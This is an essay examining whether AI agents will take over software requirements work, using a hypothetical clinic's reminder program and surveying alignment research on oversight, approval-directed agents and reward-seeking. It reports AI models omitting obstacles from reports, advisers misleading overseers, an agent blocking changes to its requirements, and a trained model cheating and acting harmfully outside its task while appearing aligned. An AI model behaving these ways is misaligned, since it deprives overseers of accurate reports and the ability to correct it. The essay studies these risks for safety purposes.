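Before the tool, a company would have valued help with either half equally. Once the company has the tool, further progress on the accidental half is worth hardly anything, so anyone selling AI to programmers has to offer help with the essential half.

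The total hours saved by automating essential work depend on how much software people build. Halving the essential work saves 25 hours per project, with or without the tool. If the clinic wants only one reminder program, its saving is the same as before. The total saving grows when people respond to cheaper software by building more of it. In 1,000 hours, a team could finish 10 projects without the tool and about 18 with it, so its essential work would rise from 500 hours to about 909. Halving that work would then free about 455 hours instead of 250.

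A similar thing seems to be happening in science. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, and now have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of AI output to verify. The backlog is also a reason not to read too much into the arithmetic, because having a reason to automate a bottleneck doesn't make people able to do it.

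Companies are at least looking for their bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's internal use of agents with the cost of human labour and measures how its researchers spend their time. With both figures, a manager can see which human task is worth automating next.

Waiting for answers adds to the pressure. Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes to write a change but has a question for the clinic's manager, who takes four hours to reply. If the agent asks, the job takes 250 minutes, 96% of which is spent waiting. If it guesses instead, is wrong one time in five, and each wrong guess takes five hours to discover and repair, the average job takes 10 minutes plus a fifth of 300, or 70 minutes. Guessing is then more than three times as fast. Asking is faster on average only if a wrong guess takes more than 20 hours to discover and repair, because a fifth of that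 time exceeds the four-hour wait.

All of these figures are invented, but the threshold helps explain when the clinic would let the agent guess. An awkwardly worded reminder takes far less than 20 hours to fix, so the clinic would sensibly let the agent guess at the wording. It wouldn't let the agent guess whether a text might reveal a patient's treatment to the family, because that mistake can't be undone.

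### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not keep AI in an advisory role. Gwern was answering a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool reports the result to the user, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. An AI that drafted specifications but changed nothing without somebody's approval would be a tool in this sense.

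Gwern replies on economic grounds that a human step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in its decisions, speeding up the algorithm can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast. Competitors who remove the person will win, even if their algorithm is worse in other respects. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that Knight Capital's staff could not stop their trading software in time when it went wrong, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop.

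Gwern's other reply is that acting makes an AI better at learning things. Researchers who may stop a clinical trial once the answer is clear often need only a fraction of the participants a fixed design would require. An AI that chooses what to look at next has the same advantage. This applies directly to elicitation. In Ferrari and colleagues' practice interviews, the analyst asked about file formats only because the art expert had just mentioned photo libraries. A tool given a written summary of the interview could not have asked. Gwern adds that an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always choose not to act, but concedes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

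Coding has gone the way Gwern expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company changed. Between 2023 and 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them into their text editors. Then agents began to edit whole files, and they can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Copying and pasting was the kind of human step that Gwern thought would disappear, and it took about three years. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same commercial explanation, that AI companies try to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

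However, the argument shows only that some autonomy is better than none, and people can stop anywhere between giving an AI no freedom and giving it all it could use. The clinic could let an agent read complaints but not contact patients, and still get much of the benefit. Similarly, trading firms let their algorithms act without approval, but only from a short list of permitted actions. People may also be slower to give up deciding what their software is for than they were to give up copying and pasting, which was accidental work that nobody valued for its own sake.

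### Four small steps

The clinic could end up with an AI in charge of requirements through a series of changes that each look like a minor convenience, without any manager deciding to give it that role.

AI can be drawn into the essential part when the specification has a gap. Some appointments have no phone number, and nobody has specified what to do about them. The agent could skip those patients, alert the receptionist or use a relative's number. It skips them, which is easiest to program, and the clinic now has a rule that patients without a number get no reminder. As Sirqueira and Faciroli put it, AI "transforms ambiguity into executable behavior". The tests won't reveal the problem if the agent wrote them on the same assumption.

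Vijayvargiya and colleagues found failures in how models handle missing information, which is fairly good evidence for this step. Newer models probably ask better questions, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours is not there to answer them, so the agent still ends up guessing.

After the agent makes a few bad guesses, the clinic gives it more to read: first the receptionist's list of complaints, then the staff chat, then the records of who received a text and who turned up. Each addition fixes a real problem, and tools such as Unblocked, Shaw's example, already depend on this kind of access. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* predicts that the basic unit of engineering will be a person and an agent working together across requirements, code, tests, deployment and telemetry (the data that running software sends back about its use). An agent with that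 data is learning about more than code, even if code is all it can change.

Next, the agent starts to suggest features. From the attendance records, it might notice that patients with evening appointments forget more often, and offer to build a second reminder for them. There is demand for agents with initiative. Kevin Hou warned on Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026), a podcast episode about the coding environment Antigravity, that programmers will fall behind if they can't get an agent to "create features without you holding its hand". Hou helps to make such a product, so this is partly a sales pitch. Building a feature without help is also different from deciding that the feature is worth having. There is much less evidence that companies routinely let agents choose what to build than that agents fill gaps.

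In the last step, the agent settles trade-offs nobody looks at. The manager likes the idea of a second reminder. More texts mean fewer missed appointments, but they cost money and annoy people, so the agent has to pick a threshold, which is a single number in a 600-line change. It decides to send a second text to anyone who has missed an appointment in the past year.

Whether anyone examines the number depends on how much else they have to read. Among the GitHub developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of proposals to merge it. If all the code went into such proposals, the average proposal became about five times as long, and a reviewer who spent the same time on each would have to read about five times as fast. The 12% figure doesn't show whether the DeepMind changes that needed no human steering or contribution include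 choices like the clinic's threshold or are nearly all routine maintenance.

### Cost, law and trust

Gwern lists some of the factors that work against the adoption of agents: unusual situations, legal regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the worry that many systems will fail at once. That last worry applies strongly to software requirements. A thousand programmers interpreting a privacy rule will make different mistakes, and some will get it right, but an agent used by a thousand clinics may make the same wrong guess for all of them. Gwern allows that such concerns may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them never to go away.

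Giving an agent access also takes work. Before an agent can read attendance records, the clinic has to check that privacy law allows it, perhaps ask patients for consent, and protect the data from anyone who might trick the agent into revealing it. For a small clinic, a programmer with a notebook may be cheaper. Access takes the most work when the records are sensitive, which often means that the missing knowledge is about people.

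The effect of trust is harder to assess, because it could keep the essential work with people or draw AI into it. People who have seen an agent make a bad mistake will check its work for a while. But Sirqueira and Faciroli worry about automation bias, the tendency to overrate work that looks fluent and well organized, and they expect easy code generation to tempt organizations into spending less on elicitation. If they are right, people will come to trust agents long before the agents are reliable enough to justify it.

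### Nominal and real control

Both predictions can look the same from the outside, because the manager's name is on the approval in either case. It therefore helps to distinguish nominal control from real control. A person has nominal control if the agent needs their permission to go ahead. To have real control, they must also know what they are permitting, have time to consider it, and be able to get something different. A simple test is whether the clinic would have ended up with the same program if the manager had wanted the opposite. If so, the control was nominal.

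Control can fail this test because the reviewer is tired, as in the "fly-by approval" that the software architects described. It can also fail because an attentive reviewer doesn't have the facts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows how that could happen. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

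At the clinic, the missing file might be the list of patients who have agreed to receive texts. The agent can't find it, builds the program without the consent check and reports that the reminders are ready. The manager reads the report carefully and approves it, but would have stopped the release if one more sentence had said the check was missing. Nobody overruled the manager, but the decision to text people without their consent was made by default.

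The finding comes from only two tests, and the same models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, so they were not worse overall. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, which suggests the problem is fixable, at least where somebody has noticed it. The omissions matter here because a specification-first process depends on hearing about obstacles. An obstacle during coding is often the first sign that the specification is wrong, and a programmer who hits one normally goes back to the customer. If an agent silently works around it, the customer doesn't get to make a decision that everyone agrees is theirs.

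Skill can also wear away. Gwern describes this in advanced chess, where people played with the help of computers. In the early years, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, though they still added a great deal. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings beforehand. Gwern sees signs of the same process in the US drone programme, where a shortage of pilots is slowly reducing oversight to routine approval.

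The comparison with chess only partly fits the clinic's manager. A stronger chess program can make its human partner useless because the rules determine who has won, but nothing outside the clinic determines whether its patients would rather hear on Friday or on Sunday. The manager can still lose the understanding needed to answer such questions well. Programmers who spend a morning at the front desk learn why the clinic does things as it does, and can then tell when a proposed rule is silly. If an agent does that work for five years, the people who approve its specifications may never learn enough to object.

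People keep more real control when they review decisions before the agent builds anything, because a manager can read a one-page specification properly but not 600 lines of code. It helps even more if the agent has to list the gaps it filled, the obstacles it met, and the alternatives it rejected. The manager at the clinic would then see that "patients without a phone number get no reminder" was a choice. This only works if the list is honest and short. If the agent asks about everything, people will go back to approving its decisions without reading them carefully.

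### Which kinds of software

The evidence in late 2026 mostly supports the first prediction, that people keep the essential part. People still decide what most software is for, and even at Google DeepMind they take some part in nearly nine out of ten changes. But for the future of ordinary software, the second prediction, that AI is drawn into the essential part, looks better. Agents already fill the gaps that people leave, companies are giving them more to read, and every improvement in coding makes the remaining human work look more expensive. Most likely, people will keep the final say while AI does a growing share of the work that leads up to it. How far this goes will depend mainly on how much harm a mistake does and how easily an agent can detect its own mistakes.

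AI will probably be drawn furthest into the essential part when people make small programs for themselves. Somebody who wants a script to rename holiday photos will happily let an agent decide what to do about duplicates, because the result is visible at once and a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes. Such programs never had a separate requirements stage, so hardly anyone will notice that an AI is deciding the requirements.

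Online shops, games and other products with many users are likely to follow. Their owners already collect detailed data on what users do, and a mistake usually costs only some sales. An agent with access to that data can propose a feature, build it and see whether people use it, without interviewing anyone. Commercial pressure is also strongest here, because competitors can copy each other within weeks.

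Software written for a single organization, such as the clinic's reminders or DNV's inspection program, should change more slowly. Much of the knowledge is in people's heads, there are too few users for anyone to learn it from the data, and departments have to agree. An agent might still take over the meeting notes, the first drafts and the search for contradictions, but somebody from the organization would have to go aboard the ship.

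People have the strongest reasons to keep the essential part of the work for themselves when the software is for payroll, medical devices or aircraft. A wrong rule can do far more harm than a delay, and regulators want a person who can explain the rule. But there is also pressure to automate, because these specifications take a lot of expensive work. If AI drafts them, an engineer may sign a statement about how much weight a landed aircraft puts on its wheels without considering whether it is true in a crosswind.

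Purely formal problems, such as finding a minimum spanning tree, don't fit either prediction, because AI can take over nearly all the essential work and still be confined to code.

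## Whether requirements work involves steering the world

Premise 5 is that an AI must steer outcomes in the world, not only in the code, to do the essential part of software work well. But the essential part includes several jobs, and some involve far more steering than others.

### Four roles at the clinic

Suppose the clinic books 1,000 appointments a month and patients miss 100 of them. An AI could predict how patients will respond to a particular text message, or whether the receptionist will have time to answer replies. It could list possible designs for the reminder program and the effects of each. It could choose one of those designs and write the specification. Or it could release the program, watch who turns up, and keep adjusting the texts to cut missed appointments.

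| Role | What the AI must know | What it selects for | What reaches the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | How patients and staff behave | Accurate estimates | Estimates, if somebody acts on them |
| Listing designs | The same, plus costs, the law and what the program can do | Designs the clinic might reasonably want | A short list for the manager |
| Choosing a design | The same, plus how the clinic weighs attendance against cost and annoyance | The best predicted result | A specification, once somebody builds and releases the program |
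| Releasing and adjusting | The same, plus fresh records of who turned up | Fewer missed appointments | Every text to every patient |

The knowledge the AI needs grows only a little from row to row. An AI that only predicts attendance has to understand patients nearly as well as one that runs the whole program. The share of decisions left to the manager changes more.

Even when the manager chooses from a list, whoever wrote the list has already made much of the decision by choosing what to leave out. Ten sending times, twenty wordings and five rules about who gets a text make 1,000 possible designs, and the manager will read perhaps five.

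An AI that chooses a design is steering outcomes by definition, because it picks the design for its predicted results. Jackson and Zave also steered outcomes when they had the turnstile lock its barrier so that nobody could enter without paying. So premise 5 is true in a weak sense. This is not worrying in itself, since people steer outcomes in the same sense whenever they set an alarm clock. It would be more worrying if an AI that chose designs well also had goals of its own, or if its plans were dangerous no matter who carried them out.

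### Why the roles may run together

Yudkowsky argued for something close to this in online discussions with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021. He described the dangerous kind of thinking as a search for actions whose results score highly. That description closely matches how an AI finds a specification that secures a requirement (an S for which E, S ⊢ R). The AI considers ways the machine could behave, predicts the results of each, and keeps one whose results satisfy the requirement.

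Ngo asked about an AI that only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. He saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype a superintelligent AI's design for microscopic machines into an email instead of letting the AI send it to the laboratory.

He also suggested imagining a time machine in place of a mind. It has no thoughts or desires, and outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. If killing its builders leads to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them. The danger then comes from a fact about the world, namely that killing them has that result.

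Suppose a device prints whichever specification leads to the fewest missed appointments. With a plain reminder, patients book 1,000 appointments and miss 60, so the clinic sees 940 people. Another specification threatens patients with a $50 charge for not turning up. Patients who can't be sure of getting there stop booking, so the clinic has only 900 bookings, and patients miss 36 of them. The device prints the second specification because 36 is less than 60, although the clinic now sees only 864 people. The outcome is the same if a manager reads the specification, likes the figure of 36 and signs it. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post, makes the same point in general terms. It attributes the problem to the difficulty of the search, so the problem also arises for an oracle, a system that only outputs plans.

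Yudkowsky doubted, too, that training would produce one planning ability without the others. An AI that drives red cars well can hardly be far from driving blue ones. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains went on to build nuclear power plants. He counted modelling human psychology in great detail among the more dangerous things to ask of an AI, and requirements work calls for some of that whenever customers leave things unsaid. (He put writing AI code in the same group, so he would not consider an AI safe just because it only wrote code.)

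This is a good argument against assuming that an AI is safe because a person carries out its plans. But according to Yudkowsky, the danger depends on how hard the plan is to find. His example of a perfectly safe planner is a one-line program that tells Ngo to go and save the world, because no work went into the plan. In his comments on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he was content for an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but not for it to design nanomachinery. Planning the clinic's reminders is far easier than that. A manager could have thought of the $50 threat without help, and would probably drop it on hearing that a hundred patients a month had stopped booking.

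### Prediction and planning without a goal

Ngo thought that AIs could pursue goals to different degrees, depending on their training. For example, the part of the brain that recognizes a mouse does not itself try to catch it. Yudkowsky agreed, but noted that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. Ngo replied in effect that people seek power partly because their ancestors had to survive and compete, whereas an AI trained to answer questions would gain little from such drives. He imagined an AI that excelled at experiments lasting a few days but lost track of what it was doing after a month.

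He also distinguished a system that outputs a plan for any situation it is given from an agent trying to achieve something in its own situation. Yudkowsky accepted that the first was possible and would be somewhat less dangerous, but said it was only one line of code away from the second, since anybody could give it the real situation and connect its output to the world.

At the clinic, both of them have a point. An AI that chooses a design when the manager asks doesn't need to care what happens afterwards. But in an afternoon, a programmer could set it to run every month on new attendance records, and to release and adjust the texts without the manager. The two roles are different, but which one the AI has depends on how people set it up, and they are already under pressure to delegate more.

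*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* gives his positive case. AI mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems far less general than people had expected to need, and he expected the same for programming and many other white-collar jobs. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from AI trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results without setting it a bounded task. He thought this was a long way off, partly because long-term feedback from the real world arrives slowly. That is reassuring for a single clinic, which produces only twelve monthly results a year, but less so for a company that runs reminders for a thousand clinics and collects 12,000. Yudkowsky could accept one reading of Ngo's case for safer training methods, but he attributed the safety entirely to the tasks being bounded.

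Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but designed to have no goals and very limited affordances. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question, without carrying anything over from one question to the next. Each question has only one correct probability given the theories, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. They acknowledge that real training would only approximate this.

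For the clinic, this is an excellent predictor. It could, for instance, estimate how likely a patient is to attend after a plain text on Friday. The design also addresses a problem with ordinary predictors. Suppose the AI forecasts that a patient will miss an appointment, so the receptionist gives the same slot to somebody else. The patient turns up, waits an hour, and misses the next appointment out of annoyance. The forecast has helped to cause the kind of absence it predicted, and training on the clinic's records would reward it. Bengio and colleagues would ask for the probability in an imagined world where the forecast had no effect, and would keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world.

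Choosing a design is harder to keep free of goals. Another program could ask the Scientist AI about each of the 1,000 designs and keep the one predicted to have the fewest missed appointments. The predictor would still have no goal, but the two programs together would steer toward fewer missed appointments. Bengio and colleagues concede that people could turn their system into an agent by asking it how to achieve something and continuously feeding it the result of each action. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and the law to prevent this.

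The Scientist AI is also meant to serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. It could warn the clinic that the $50 threat would drive patients away, but somebody would first have to count losing those patients as a harm, and nobody had mentioned it. A guardrail therefore needs its own requirements, which can be as tacit as the program's.

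### Advice that leaves the choice to people

In his 2019 report, Drexler starts from the job people want done and sketches an AI design service that is close to requirements engineering. One component talks to the client and turns the conversation into an informal description. Another translates between that description and a formal specification as the client refines the objectives. Others generate, simulate and score designs. No component has the task of optimizing the state of the world, and human oversight is part of the job because the purpose is to find out what people want.

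An adviser of this kind might still manipulate its client. Drexler argues that this depends on how the adviser's developers score its advice. Suppose a design would prevent 40 missed appointments a month if the clinic adopted it. Given an honest description, the manager adopts it with a probability of 50%. If the description leaves out the likely complaints, the probability rises to 90%. Let *v* be the benefit if the manager accepts and *p* the probability of acceptance:

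- Scoring by actual results gives *p* × *v*, which is 20 for the honest description and 36 for the misleading one.
- Scoring by results *if the manager accepts* gives *v*, which is 40 for both.

Misleading the manager raises the score by 16 under the first rule but gains nothing under the second, because the second score doesn't depend on how likely the manager is to accept. Developers can therefore use the second rule to reward good advice without rewarding persuasion.

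This works well for the manager, but it doesn't protect the patients. The reminders work by influencing patients, so a frightening text that gets people to come in scores high even under the second rule. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding perverse options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He suggests presenting several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and leaving out any that another option beats on every count.

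| Design | Missed appointments a month | Monthly cost | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 60 | $50 | 2 |
| Two texts | 50 | $100 | 15 |
| Phone call from the receptionist | 40 | $1,500 | 1 |

In this invented example, no design beats another on all three measures, so the manager has a real choice. The $50 threat, with 36 missed appointments, would also be on the list unless someone added a column for patients who stop booking.

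Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategy seldom has to be fast. But he warns that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive. He also says that applications with direct effects on people raise different concerns from basic AI research. He leaves them out of his argument that people can oversee fast research without slowing it down. The clinic's program is one of those applications.

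Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has proposed AI agents that can act but are approval-directed. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, whereas a goal-directed agent looks for the action with the best outcome. At the clinic, an approval-directed agent would estimate whether the manager, given a few hours to think, would approve of threatening this patient with a charge. The manager would probably disapprove, even if the threat worked.

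Christiano expects such an agent to fail gently. If the manager rates actions carelessly, the agent will do mediocre work and someone will notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error.

The manager has to rate actions carefully, though. Christiano's example is a bridge that might collapse, and the clinic could have a similar problem. Suppose a new message format has a 1% chance of displaying diagnoses on locked phones, and the AI expects that the manager would know whether it does. If the manager rates the better format 1 and the other 0, the new format has an expected rating of 0.99 and the old one 0.01, so the AI chooses the new one despite the risk. The manager should instead rate the old format almost as high as the new one when the new one is safe, say 0.995. The old format's expected rating is then 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, which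 is higher than the new format's 0.99, so the AI keeps the old one.

Christiano advises overseers to give higher ratings to actions they expect to have better consequences. The agent therefore still steers the world, but it is guided by the manager's judgment. Because the agent does only what looks good to both of them, it may pass over an excellent design that the manager doesn't understand. It also has to predict the manager well, which takes a good deal of knowledge about people.

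Training could undermine the proposal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an AI trained on feedback from an evaluator who can make mistakes may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Suppose the manager has approved only good designs so far. The rules "propose what the manager would approve after long thought" and "propose what looks good to the manager at a glance" both fit those approvals perfectly. They give different answers once a design has a flaw that is hard to see.

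### When requirements change every month

Suppose the clinic adds evening hours in January, a privacy rule takes effect in February, and a second site opens in March. If the manager keeps making the decisions, the AI can start afresh each month. The manager describes what has changed, the AI lists options and predicts their results, and the manager chooses. The AI needs up-to-date records, but it doesn't need a goal that lasts from January to February, because the clinic provides the continuity. A month also gives the manager plenty of time to read a short list of options, which would not be true if the AI had to decide every minute whom to text next.

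Giving the AI a longer-term goal can change which design it picks. Suppose it can design text reminders that patients can reply to, or ones they can't. Replies let patients cancel early, so they miss 50 appointments in the first month, compared with 55 without replies. But patients also use replies to complain, so the manager sends fewer texts, and missed appointments rise to 70 a month. An AI with the longer-term goal would therefore pick the design without replies.

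| | First month | Each of the next five months | Six-month total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients can reply | 50 | 70 | 400 |
| Patients cannot reply | 55 | 55 | 330 |

An AI that minimizes this month's figure allows replies, but one that minimizes the six-month total blocks them, because complaints would lead the manager to change the requirement. The longer time span is enough to give the AI a reason to prevent a change of mind, even if nobody gave it that goal and it has no hostility towards patients. Software customers change their minds all the time.

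Each of the safer designs has a weak point here. The monthly cycle of predicting, acting and feeding back the results can become the loop that Bengio and colleagues warn about. The cycle stays outside the predictor only if the manager really chooses among its suggestions, and a manager who takes the top one every month isn't really choosing. An approval-directed agent might rely on January's approvals after February's privacy rule has made them out of date. Christiano's remedy would be for the manager to approve of the agent asking, which is sensible as long as the agent can tell when it needs to ask. Drexler's services would repeat the conversation with the client each month, which would take more of the client's time.

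### Knowledge, planning, goals and power

The clinic case separates four things that premise 5 treats as one.

| | Does requirements work need it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | Yes, a lot, even for prediction |
| Planning about the world | Yes, for choosing a design, and to some extent for listing designs |
| Lasting goals in the world | No, if people hold the goals and restate them when something changes |
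| Power to act on the world | A little for elicitation, and much more for releasing and adjusting |

Eliciting requirements involves some power over the customer, because questions can change what people want. In Ferrari and colleagues' practice interviews, the physician settled on the software's main purpose only after the analyst pointed out a confusion. An AI interviewer could have the same effect. If its developers rewarded it for satisfied customers, it might steer customers towards requirements that are easy to meet, at the point where they are least able to notice. Drexler's scoring rule would not prevent this, because the interviewer would be influencing the goal rather than the manager's acceptance of a plan.

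The evidence therefore supports premise 5 for knowledge and planning, but not for lasting goals or extensive power. An AI that picks a design for its effect on patients is still not strictly confined to code, because it is steering something outside the code and its tests. But knowledge and planning alone do not produce the AI that MIRI fears, which keeps a goal of its own and treats people as obstacles to it. Yudkowsky would answer that a strong enough search is dangerous even without such a goal. That objection is serious when nobody can check the plan, but people can check a plan for sending reminders.

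### Whether training on long tasks spreads goals

An AI could acquire lasting goals in training even if its job didn't need them. Researchers have recently measured several related things, but mostly not lasting goals themselves.

Skill at pursuing an assigned goal carries over from one field to another. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its success rate on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points. The model got better at selecting goals, keeping track of the information it needed, sticking to the larger objective, and checking that the work was finished. This agrees with Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars, at least for skills. But getting better at assigned tasks doesn't by itself give a model an agenda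 of its own.

The same limitation applies to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), which describes training a coding model on 1,700 tasks and testing it on six outside benchmarks. One benchmark consists of builds lasting several hours, and the training included no tasks of that length. The tests measure what the model can do but don't measure what it pursues when nobody has set it a task.

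Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, came closer to measuring a goal. They tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses that style 70% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero.

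They applied this to successive versions of a model from a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps for other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The late version's honesty also depended much more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

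A model like that would be a poor requirements engineer. If it believed its grader rewarded finished specifications, it might not ask a question that would delay finishing one. But the experiment measured sensitivity to a grader during a task, so it is weak evidence of what such a model would seek over several months at a clinic.

Good dispositions can spread as well. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports replacing 5% of a model's training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The model improved on alignment tests unrelated to health, including by 26.4 percentage points on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks. So training in one field can change behaviour in another, for better or worse depending on what the training rewards.

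In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) looked for lasting goals more directly by training a large model on 80 environments in which they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated tests it would carry out long sequences of harmful actions outside its assigned task to get a high score. It appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. Its goal was therefore narrow and short-lived, even though it would act outside the task to achieve it. This is some evidence against the idea that hard training on such tasks automatically produces lasting ambitions, but it comes from one model, and the researchers warn that ordinary behavioural tests made its misalignment very hard to detect.
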